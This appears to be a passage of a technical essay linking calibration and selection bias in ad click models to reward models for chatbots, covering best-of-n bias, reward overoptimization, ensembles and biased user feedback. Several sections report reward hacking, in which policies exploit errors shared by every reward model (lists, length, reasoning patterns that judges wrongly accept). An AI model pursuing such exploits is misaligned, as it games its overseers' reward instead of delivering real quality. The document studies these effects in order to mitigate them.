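bias ≈ (retraining variance ÷ standard deviation of scores) × average standardized score of the selected ads

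The retraining variance measures how much an ad's score would change if engineers trained the model again. A standardized score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. It averages about 1.8 for the top 10% of candidates and 2.4 for the top 2%, so stricter selection produces a larger bias. But it also increases the selected ads' predicted advantage over the average ad, and in the same proportion. The bias is always the same share of that advantage, namely the retraining variance divided by the variance of the scores. One correction therefore works for every cutoff:

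1. Train the click model and compute its log-odds for a sample of current candidate ads. This sample needs no click labels.
2. Train the model again. A new random seed is enough for a neural network. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so engineers instead retrain it on a bootstrap sample, which they draw from the training data with replacement.
3. Subtract each model's average log-odds from its scores. For each ad, take half the squared difference between the two results, then average over the ads. This estimates the retraining variance.
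4. Compute λ = 1 − retraining variance ÷ variance of the first model's log-odds across ads.
5. Replace each log-odds with λ × log-odds + (1 − λ) × average log-odds.

If the scores have a variance of 1 and the retraining variance is 0.1, λ is 0.9. With an average log-odds of −3, an ad scored at −1 moves to −1.2, and its predicted CTR falls from 26.9% to 23.1%. The order of the ads stays the same.

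The method doubles the computation needed for training but adds none when serving ads. Fan and colleagues rejected a common alternative from reinforcement learning, selecting with one model and estimating with another, because it would double the computation needed for serving.

They tested the correction on simulated data, using a logistic regression trained on 3,000 examples, and on 15 million Criteo ad displays, using a neural network that Meta released. In both tests, clicks were more common in the training data than among the test candidates, as happens when a company trains on past winners. The table shows how much the average prediction for the selected ads exceeded their CTR.

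| Data and correction | Top 2% selected | Top 10% selected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, none | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Simulated, shrinkage | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Criteo, none | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Criteo, shrinkage | −0.4% | −0.5% |
| Criteo, Platt scaling | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Criteo, Platt scaling and shrinkage | 0.9% | 0.9% |

On Criteo, shrinkage alone brought the bias closest to zero on average, but its results varied much more between runs than those of the combined method. Platt scaling removed only part of the bias because Fan and colleagues fitted it to data that resembled the training set rather than the candidates.

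The method assumes that ads with the same features have the same chance of a click in the training data and at selection (no concept drift). This holds in the Criteo test because Fan and colleagues shuffled the displays before splitting them and then changed only the mix of ads. In a live system, a seasonal fall in CTRs could cause an error much larger than 3%, and shrinkage would not correct it. The derivation also assumes that the model's errors average out to zero over many retrainings. An error shared by two copies would not show up as a difference between their predictions, so the estimated retraining variance would be too small.

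### Disagreement between copies of a click model

Predictions from copies of Google's click network differed by up to 20% on average, which gives a sense of how large maximization bias could be. If the copies' relative errors are independent and normally distributed, a 20% average difference means that each prediction has a standard error of about 18%. Among ten ads with the same true CTR, the highest prediction would then be about 27% too high on average. Halving the disagreement would reduce this to about 14%. The bias is smaller when the ads' true CTRs differ, because errors then less often determine which ad has the highest prediction.

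Anil and colleagues tried several ways to make the copies agree. Averaging three networks lowered the difference between the copies' predictions from 17% to 12%, and anti-distillation, which pushes the averaged networks to differ, lowered it to 10%. They decided against ensembles because several networks are harder to maintain and a single network was more accurate with the same compute. The smoother activation function they adopted instead reduced the difference at least as much with one network and improved accuracy by 0.1%.

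Engineers can't tell from the average disagreement which predictions to trust, so McMahan and colleagues developed an uncertainty score for individual ads. Their logistic regression keeps a separate learning rate for each feature, and the rate falls as the model sees more examples with that feature. The score is the sum of the learning rates of the features present in an ad display, weighted by the features' values. It is an upper bound on how far one more training example could move the prediction's log-odds. A new ad with rare keywords gets a high score. Computing the score takes about as much work as computing the prediction.

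McMahan and colleagues needed displays with known click probabilities to test the uncertainty score, so they trained a model on real data, treated its predictions as the true CTRs, and generated artificial clicks from them. They then trained a second model on these clicks with slightly different features. It made larger errors where its uncertainty scores were higher. The scores performed about as well as retraining the model on 32 random subsamples. Google wanted such estimates to decide how often to show ads with little data, but they could also help correct maximization bias for individual ads.

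### The best of 16 responses

Best-of-n creates the same bias. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning response's average score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.

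Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of a score is real. When the averages are zero, it is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Both variances are 1, so the winner is worth half its score, or 1.25. The table repeats the calculation for other values of n.

| n | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Quality of the best response |
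|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |

The ad correction works perfectly here. Two reward models with independent errors would have a retraining variance of 1, so λ = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and the winner's corrected score would average 1.25. Uniform rescaling doesn't change which response wins, but the corrected score can help decide whether to draw more responses or forecast how people will rate the winners.

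Ordinary calibration may not be enough, even for a user-signal model whose scores are comparable across prompts. Suppose average quality also varies between prompts, with a variance of 3. Over all responses, the variance of quality is then 4 and that of the error is still 1, so a curve fitted to the pooled data would multiply scores by 0.8. It would predict an average quality of 2.0 for the winners of best-of-16, but their actual average is only 1.25. The prediction is too high because much of the variation in the pooled data comes from real differences between prompts, while best-of-n chooses among responses to the same prompt, where error accounts for a larger share of the variation in scores.

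Selecting with one model and estimating with another takes less computation for best-of-n than for ads. The second reward model only has to score the winner, which adds one evaluation to the first model's 16. If its errors are independent of the first model's, its score for the winner averages 1.25 without any correction.

To improve the choice itself, the developer needs to know which scores are less reliable. Suppose response A scores 2.5 with an error variance of 1, and response B scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25. A's expected quality is 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25 and B's is 2.0 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6, so B is the better choice, even though using the same λ for both would keep A ahead.

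### When more optimization lowers quality

In these calculations, drawing more responses always helps, though less than the scores suggest. With real reward models, quality can start to fall. Gao and colleagues measured this with labels from a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, on which they trained proxies, smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold scores. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the results:

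best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The gold score starts at zero, and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

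Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

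Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors expected quality always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think these errors lower α, while β mostly reflects systematic failures on text unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula remains uncertain.

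Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

M comparisons give limited information about which responses are good. Once K exceeds about log M, moving the policy further brings no more gain and risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify increasing K by only about 2.3.

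Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then looked for the best gold score with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so returns clearly diminish, but the two formulas fit almost equally well. On the larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better.

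The proof assumes an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected quality given all the labels, as in the comparison of A and B. With this proxy, extra optimization stops helping but never does harm. The experiments also tested an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which only reweighted the 8,192 responses already drawn for each prompt. Since no policy could learn to write new text that exploits the proxy, the results provide little evidence about that danger.

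### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Training several reward models gives an estimate of uncertainty for each response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and

mean − c × variance

where c sets the size of the penalty. The penalty can change which response wins, but it isn't the same as shrinkage. If the five models estimated the error variances of A and B correctly, c = 0.5 would give A 2.0 and B 1.88, so A would still win. With c = 1, B would win by 1.75 to 1.5. A penalty also lowers uncertain scores that are already below average, whereas shrinkage raises them toward the mean. Developers have to tune c, though Coste and colleagues found that many values worked well.

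The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge and drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, best-of-n still over-optimized the mean, but not the minimum or the penalized score. In reinforcement learning, using the minimum or the penalized score reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

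Ensembles need a lot of memory and computation at the size of current reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten small output layers on one shared 2-billion-parameter model, which takes about 9 gigabytes instead of 90. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other lightweight variants, such as averaging the weights of several reward models or giving each member its own small set of added weights (LoRA). In one comparison it cites, LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an estimate that developers can add to a single trained reward model, much like Google's score for click predictions. All these methods save memory and computation by sharing most of the network, so they can easily miss errors in the shared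 part.

Even separate models often make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure the benefit of an ensemble by its effective number of independent members, which is J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ) for J models whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ. They found that four reward models counted as only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. In the best-of-16 example, averaging four models would raise the winner's quality from 1.25 to 1.58 if their errors were independent, but only to 1.37 with this correlation. The true benefit may be somewhat larger, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, whose own errors look like errors that all four models share.

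They also compared six ways of using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote the answers, and at least one was correct for 37% of the test problems. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, the best single model for 7.5%, and the minimum and the uncertainty penalty for 10.8% each. None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable on 120 problems. Over all possible panels, using five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. It much more clearly reduced how much the scores overestimated the chosen answer.

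### Errors that every copy shares

The ad correction assumes that retraining reveals the model's errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how far this holds for reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On ordinary test data, the models' accuracy had a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

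Reward models from the same pretraining run, by contrast, overestimated each other's highest-scored responses. Repeating only the fine-tuning, as most laboratories would, therefore underestimates the random error. On a summarization task, best-of-n with a single reward model had an average win rate of 85.3% against the original policy. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and one whose members also differed in pretraining reached 90%.

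Some errors appeared in every copy of the reward model. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot policy with reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing lists rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50%, both with the full ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Another policy learned to write summaries twice as long. A third, trained for factual accuracy, wrote short summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members can disagree about responses near the training data but make the same errors on responses far from it.

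Even a small shared error can have this effect. Under the formula for the optimal policy with a KL penalty, raising the share of lists from 8% to 50% multiplies their odds by 11.5, which requires a score advantage of 2.4 × β, or about a quarter of a point when β = 0.1. If every reward model adds the same quarter point to every list, the variance across models doesn't change, so an uncertainty penalty can't discourage lists.

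Shared errors also inflate the estimate of λ. In the best-of-16 example, suppose the errors of two copies have a correlation of 0.56. The retraining variance would then be 0.44, although the true error variance is 1. This gives λ = 0.78 and a corrected score of 1.94 for a winner whose true value is 1.25.

More copies can't solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error common to all of them. If every judge overrates lists by one point, the scores are exactly what accurate judges would give if lists really were one point better. A developer needs outside evidence, such as human labels or checkable answers. Afrin and Shihab propose a statistical guarantee based on two independent measures of quality, but with 80 pairs of responses it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise one would take around 100,000 pairs.

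*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why averaging reward models reduces reward hacking. It proves that a policy's gain on the proxy reward carries over to the true reward if the two rewards are close on the original policy's responses, and it derives how fast an ensemble's average converges. This is consistent with the gains from averaging out random errors, but if the models share an error, their average converges to a score that still contains it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined judgments of several language models first became more accurate at school mathematics, then less accurate, while its reward kept rising. It had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong. Accuracy had also collapsed in training with a single judge, although the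 reward was smoother with the ensemble.

Reinforcement learning breaks a second assumption, that the candidates don't depend on the reward model's errors. It makes overrated responses more common, so after enough training the average response is overrated too. Shrinking scores toward the mean can't correct an error in the mean. Afrin and Shihab's bounds on the overestimate don't cover policy training in which the errors no longer average zero. Best-of-n with a fixed policy avoids this shift, but with a very large n it will still select rare responses that the reward model badly overrates, as Gao and colleagues' results show.

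The assumption of no concept drift probably suits reward models better than click models. A reward model takes the whole response as input, while a click model takes only some features of a display. People's opinion of a fixed text is also likely to change more slowly than their interest in an ad, which can change within weeks. Meta's later reward models stayed accurate on older pairs, which suggests that the responses had changed more than people's judgments of them.

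Fresh labels on the current policy's responses can expose errors that all the copies share. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit of dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds and training a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances d add up, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. Log k is 0.69 for two rounds, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four, so each extra round adds less. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, most methods likewise gained little after the third round. The rounds don't change α, which reflects random error, so reducing that error still requires better reward models or an ensemble.

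## Labels shaped by the system that collects them

A click model learns only from ads that the platform chose to show, and the platform chose them partly on the model's own predictions. If the model overestimates an ad, the ad wins auctions and the missing clicks soon expose the error, but if it underestimates a new ad, nobody sees the ad and no clicks arrive to correct the estimate. A reward model trained on user signals has the same problem, because users react only to responses the chatbot has sent. Most users don't react, which adds a second selection effect that ad platforms largely avoid.

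### Why logged clicks can mislead

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from Microsoft's search engine Bing. It compares two groups of 2,000 result pages with at least two ads above the search results. The click model had predicted a CTR below 15% for the top ad in one group and 15% or more in the other. The table shows how often users clicked the second ad, first on all pages and then split by the model's prediction for that ad.

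| Top ad's predicted CTR | All pages | Low prediction for second ad | High prediction for second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

A strong top ad seems to help the ad below it across all pages, but seems to hurt it within each of the other two columns, which split the pages by the second prediction. This is probably because people who search with a purchase in mind click more on every ad, and their searches also tend to have strong top ads. Splitting the pages removes some of the effect of purchase intent, but Bottou and colleagues warn that another, unknown common cause could reverse the conclusion again.

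### Recalibrating inside the loop

McMahan and colleagues warned in 2013 that, without strong assumptions, nobody can guarantee calibration if each correction changes which ads appear. They drew on McMahan and Muralidharan's *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (2012), which studied correction curves that map a model's raw prediction to a new one and assumed unlimited data to rule out sampling noise.

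In one example, ad A has a true CTR of 70% and a bid of 4, while ad B has a true CTR of 10% and a bid of 2. The model gives both ads the same raw prediction, so any correction curve gives them the same corrected prediction p. The system shows an ad when its bid × p is at least 1, the cost of a display.

| Corrected prediction | Ads shown | Observed CTR | Value per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | None | None | 0 |
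| 25% to just under 50% | A | 70% | 1.8 |
| 50% or more | A and B | 40% | 1.0 |

If the prediction is 70%, ads A and B both appear and the observed CTR is 40%. When engineers lower the prediction to 40%, only A appears and the observed CTR rises to 70%. They then raise the prediction again, and the cycle never ends. Showing A alone is the most valuable outcome, but it requires a prediction well below A's true CTR.

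The loop can also settle on a prediction that is calibrated but yields little value. Suppose four ads with the same raw prediction have CTRs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and bids of 10, 6.7, 5 and 4. If the model predicts 10%, only the first ad appears. Users click it 10% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but showing the ad is worth exactly what it costs. The other three ads never appear, so the data can't reveal that a better calibrated prediction exists. If the model predicts 25%, all four ads appear, the model is again perfectly calibrated, and the total value per query is 1.43.

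When only one ad can appear, finding the most valuable curve is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently on large problems. McMahan and Muralidharan prove that these difficulties disappear if the bid and the query carry no information about the CTR beyond the raw prediction. This condition fails in the first example because the higher bidder also has the higher CTR. They consider the condition strong but not unrealistic, since click models already use the query as an input, and suggest testing it with experiments that randomly change the mix of ads.

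For a chatbot, the equivalent condition applies to anything else that helps decide which response users see. Meta combined P[Love], its predictor of hearts, with scores for helpfulness and safety. Selection preserves P[Love]'s calibration if those scores don't help predict hearts once P[Love]'s prediction is known. A developer can check this by comparing the heart rates of responses with high and low helpfulness scores but the same P[Love] prediction.

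### Exploration and inverse weighting

An ad platform can break the loop by choosing some ads at random. This exploration traffic costs a little revenue, but it produces labels for ads that would otherwise have none. The platform also logs the propensity of each display, the probability with which it chose the ad it showed. It can then estimate how a different selection rule would have performed:

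estimated CTR = average of [click × (new rule's probability ÷ logged propensity)]

where a click counts as 1 and a non-click as 0. This method is called inverse propensity weighting.

Suppose three ads match a query. The current system shows A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%, and their true CTRs are 4%, 5% and 8%. The platform wants to know what would happen if it showed all three equally often. Over 10,000 displays, the current system would typically log the following.

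| Ad | Displays | Clicks | Weight of each click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 320 | 0.33 ÷ 0.80 = 0.42 | 133 |
| B | 1,500 | 75 | 0.33 ÷ 0.15 = 2.2 | 167 |
| C | 500 | 40 | 0.33 ÷ 0.05 = 6.7 | 267 |
| Total | 10,000 | 435 | | 567 |

The raw log has a CTR of 4.35%. The weighted estimate is 5.67%, which is the true average of the three ads. For a single query, the platform could compute three separate CTRs instead, but the weighting also works across millions of queries that each have their own ads and propensities and only a few displays.

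Small propensities make the estimate noisy, because a few clicks then get most of the weight. The next table varies C's share of the displays. B has 15% and A has the rest, except in the first row, where all three have equal shares.

| C's propensity | Displays of C | Weight of a click on C | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3,333 | 1 | 0.2 points |
| 5% | 500 | 6.7 | 0.5 points |
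| 0.5% | 50 | 67 | 1.3 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 333 | 3.0 points |

In the last row, the estimate is about 3.0% if nobody clicks C, 6.3% after one click and 9.7% after two. The formula is still right on average, but a single estimate is too noisy to rely on. If C's propensity is zero, no weight can make up for the missing data.

Bottou and colleagues handle this by discarding examples whose weight exceeds a limit, in practice the fifth-largest weight in the data, and then bounding how much the discarded examples could add to the estimate. Discarding C in the last row leaves an estimate of 3.0%, with a third of the new rule's displays unaccounted for. If no ad has a CTR above 20%, the true value lies between 3.0% and 9.7%, apart from sampling error. A wide range means the platform needs to explore more, while a large sampling error means it needs more data of the kind it already has.

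They also reduce noise by using a click model to predict the outcome under the new rule and weighting only the model's errors. If the propensities are correct, the estimate stays unbiased even when the model is poor. The benefit is small for rare events. Even a perfect model would cut C's contribution to the variance by only 8%, because most of that variance comes from the randomness of individual clicks. For hearts, which appear on 0.1% of messages, the reduction would be 0.1%.

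### The Bing experiment

Bottou and colleagues tested the weighting on reserves, the minimum scores that ads must reach to appear above Bing's search results. They wanted to know how clicks and revenue would change if all of these reserves were higher or lower. For each page, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number with a mean of 1, which fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The experiment collected 22 million pages in five weeks.

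Bottou and colleagues estimated the effect of lowering reserves by 18% by weighting each page by the probability density of its multiplier under the lower setting divided by the density under the original one. A page with a multiplier of 0.7 gets a weight of about 1.6, and a page with a multiplier of 1.3 gets about 0.4. The estimated ad counts, click counts and revenue closely matched those measured on a separate share of traffic where reserves had been lowered by 18%. The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent ads compared with unmodified traffic, but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

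Users see the ads on a page but not the reserves, so two multipliers that produce the same page must lead to the same clicks. Bottou and colleagues therefore replaced the probability of the exact multiplier with the probability of the page that users saw. This made the weights less extreme and let the team estimate clicks accurately for a much wider range of reserves from the same data.

The estimates hold only if users and advertisers don't change their behavior in response. Filling pages with irrelevant ads might raise revenue for five weeks while teaching users to ignore ads, and weighting the logs would not reveal that change in users. Bottou and colleagues recommend also tracking measures such as human ratings of ad relevance.

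### Position bias

Users are more likely to notice an ad at the top of a page, so its clicks partly reflect where it was. A simple model, which Bottou and colleagues use when tuning Bing's auction, multiplies two factors:

probability of a click = effect of the position × appeal of the ad

Suppose users click ad X 6% of the time in the top position and ad Y 4% of the time in the second. If the second position halves every ad's click-through rate, Y would get 8% at the top and should rank above X. A model that ignores position keeps ranking X first, and the data collected under that ranking seem to support it.

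Estimating the position effect from ordinary logs is hard because the system puts the ads it scores highest at the top. Randomly swapping ad positions on a small share of pages solves this, since the same ads then appear in both positions regardless of their appeal. The model still assumes that a position scales every ad's CTR by the same factor.

### Clicks that have not arrived yet

Labels can also be wrong because they are late. Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, describe this problem at Twitter, where a user might click a video ad a minute, an hour or a day after it appeared. Waiting for late clicks would make the labels more accurate, but delaying model updates by even five minutes could seriously harm performance. Twitter therefore trained on each display immediately as a negative example,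 and added it to the training data again as a positive if the user later clicked.

This makes predictions too low. If users click a share p of N displays, the training data contain N negatives and pN positives, so the model learns

b = p ÷ (1 + p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Ktena and colleagues call fake negative calibration:

p = b ÷ (1 − b)

The error grows with the true rate. A true rate of 5% appears as 4.8%, but one of 33% appears as 25%. The log losses in the study suggest that around a third of Twitter's offline test examples were positive, which would help explain why the correction mattered so much there.

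Ktena and colleagues also tested a version that corrects the training loss instead of the output. It gives positives a weight of 1 + p and negatives a weight of (1 − p)(1 + p), where p is the model's current prediction. The total weights of positives and negatives are then in the ratio p to 1 − p, as they would be if all labels were correct from the start.

On Twitter's data, a neural network trained on 668 million examples had a normalized entropy of 0.92 uncorrected and 0.86 with either a weighted loss or a calibrated output. In a one-week live test, each version served 1% of traffic. Compared with the uncorrected model, the weighted loss raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% and CTR by 23%, and calibrating the output gave nearly the same results. The test did not account for advertisers' budgets, so the revenue gain might be smaller in normal operation. A third method, which undoes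 one negative update whenever a click arrives, matched the others offline but became unstable after two days of live training.

The correction assumes that every click has had time to arrive. When a new campaign starts, its first displays are all negatives, and the formula can't tell a bad ad from one whose clicks are still on the way. Ktena and colleagues leave this for future work. Another approach that they tested estimates the delay as well as the probability of a click. If the typical delay is exponential with rate λ, the chance of having no click after time t is

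1 − p + p × e^(−λt)

If a display has a 10% chance of eventually getting a click and the average delay is one day, a day-old display with no click still has a 4% chance of getting one. This approach requires the age of each example, and it improved results less than the simpler corrections did on Twitter's data.

Laboratories rarely need to correct for delay in hearts or thumbs-up, because they train reward models in batches and can wait a day for the labels. The delay model could help with slower outcomes, such as whether generated code is still in use a month later. By the time those labels were complete, the policy that wrote the code would already have been replaced.

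### Four biases in reactions to chatbots

Users choose whether to react to a chatbot's message, and Nie and colleagues found four biases in the reactions to Meta's social chatbots. Each resembles a problem in advertising, but the remedy used there doesn't always work for chatbots.

Users react only to final answers, so rejected candidates get no labels, and neither do earlier turns that helped make the final answer good. Rejected candidates are like ads that lost the auction, and exploration can provide labels for them. Credit for earlier turns is harder to assign. Advertisers have the same problem when a purchase follows several ads, and they can measure an earlier ad's contribution by withholding it from a random group of users. Chatbot developers can't leave out a turn, but they can vary the response at that turn and compare how the conversations end.

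Reactions also cluster at the end of chats, much as clicks cluster at the top of a page. Ad engineers can correct for position because the platform chooses it before the user sees anything. But no one can tell which message is the last until the user leaves, and the message itself may have caused them to leave, by answering their question or by annoying them. Dividing by an end-of-chat factor would therefore remove some real differences in quality. Comparing responses at the same turn number is safer, since the turn number is fixed before the response is written. This removes only part of the bias, because a reward model can still learn that farewells get more reactions.

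The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs by task, just as click-through rates differ between commercial and other searches. This matters little when a system compares ads for one query or responses to one prompt, but it distorts any threshold that applies to all tasks. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 2% of role-play messages and 0.5% of messages with generated images. A rejection-sampling threshold of 1% would accept most role-play messages and hardly any images. Separate thresholds for each task fix the imbalance but hide any real difference in how well the chatbot does the tasks.

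Finally, users carry their mood over from earlier turns. Someone who has enjoyed a conversation for twenty minutes may give an ordinary reply a heart, just as someone who wants to buy something clicks more on every ad. Giving the reward model the conversation history helps, but the history doesn't fully reveal the mood. Choosing at random between two responses at the same turn removes the bias from the comparison, because the user's mood can't influence which one appears. Nie and colleagues took a similar precaution when they had people compare two models. Annotators saw a response from each model at every turn, and the conversation continued with one picked at random, regardless of which the annotator preferred, so that neither model could build up a history that favored it.

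These signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, so Nie and colleagues made paid preference labels their main reward. They kept two user signals, one of which was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Every response gets this label after a fixed wait, so the label doesn't depend on which users choose to react. However, the last response is labeled negative even in a perfect conversation.

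### Estimating who would have reacted

On an ad platform, the system draws the ads and so knows their propensities. With voluntary reactions, the propensity that matters is a user's chance of reacting, and developers have to estimate it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for signals such as copying a response. They assume that a copy happens exactly when a user is satisfied and is also inclined to act. If r is the probability of satisfaction and t is the probability of acting, then

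probability of a copy = r × t

A response without a copy may still have satisfied the user. The probability that it did is

r × (1 − t) ÷ (1 − r × t)

Suppose 60% of users are satisfied and dissatisfied users never copy a response. If 90% of satisfied users copy factual answers, there is a 13% chance that an uncopied answer satisfied the user. If only 5% of satisfied users copy replies in casual conversation, that chance is 59%. Treating every uncopied response as bad would therefore be mostly right for factual answers but wrong more than half the time for casual conversation.

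ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model, one to estimate r and one to estimate t. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute r and t for a batch of responses with the current networks.
2. Give each copied response a label of 1 for both satisfaction and acting.
3. For each uncopied response, use r and t to compute the probabilities of the three remaining cases: satisfied but passive, dissatisfied but active, and dissatisfied and passive.
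4. Train both networks on these probabilities as soft labels, then repeat with the next batch.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with known quality labels. They hid the labels of all bad responses and some good ones, trained on what remained, and compared the predictions with the true labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method explained.

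| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reactions count as negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse propensity weighting barely helps here because it corrects for which responses have labels but still counts every missing reaction as a negative. Wang and colleagues then trained policies with several of the reward models for 20 steps of GRPO. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter policy responded safely 84% of the time when its reward model was trained with missing reactions as negatives, 91% with the best competing method, and 93% with ImplicitRM. The judge counted refusals as safe, so the test doesn't measure whether the policy became less helpful.

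The method's main weakness is that the data determine only the product r × t. A 3% copy rate could mean that a response satisfies 60% of users and 5% of those copy it, or that it satisfies 5% and 60% of those copy it. Both explanations fit equally well, and swapping the two networks' outputs would leave the likelihood unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the four cases are already correct, but copy data alone can't establish that they are.

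The experiments don't resolve this doubt. In the simulation, a user's chance of reacting depended only on whether the response was good, so it didn't reproduce the difference between factual questions and casual conversation that motivated the method. The share of good responses with a visible reaction ranged from 10% to 90%. If half of Meta AI's messages satisfied users and 0.1% of all messages got a heart, only 0.2% of the good ones would have a visible reaction, a fiftieth of the lowest share tested. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that real reactions include accidents, but their method treats every copied response as proof that the user was satisfied.

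They class CausalRM, a related method by many of the same researchers, with the approaches that rely on explicit feedback such as ratings. A thumbs-down is a definite negative label, which copy data lacks, but ratings need a stronger assumption about propensities. Suppose a response satisfies 60% of users, and 2% of the satisfied users rate it compared with 6% of the dissatisfied ones. Only a third of its ratings will be positive. A propensity estimated from the prompt and the response is the same for both groups, so weighting by it leaves the positive share at a third. The correction works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate the same response to the same prompt, but people with strong complaints may well rate more often.

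### What exploration would mean for a language model

A language model already explores in one sense, because it samples its words at random. It can also log the probability of every response, but these probabilities are rarely usable as propensities. If a new policy makes each of the 200 tokens in a response 5% more likely, the response's weight, which is its new probability divided by its old one, is about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues had to shrink such weights almost to 1.

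Randomizing the choice among a few candidates works better. Suppose a chatbot draws four responses, sends the highest-scoring one 95% of the time and otherwise sends one of the four at random. The top response has a propensity of 96.25% and each of the others 1.25%. Out of a million messages, 50,000 would be random choices. If users hearted 0.1% of those, the chatbot would collect about 50 hearts, enough to estimate the overall heart rate of random candidates to within about 14%, but far too few to check languages or tasks separately. A more common signal, such as whether the user continues, would give much more precise estimates from the same traffic.

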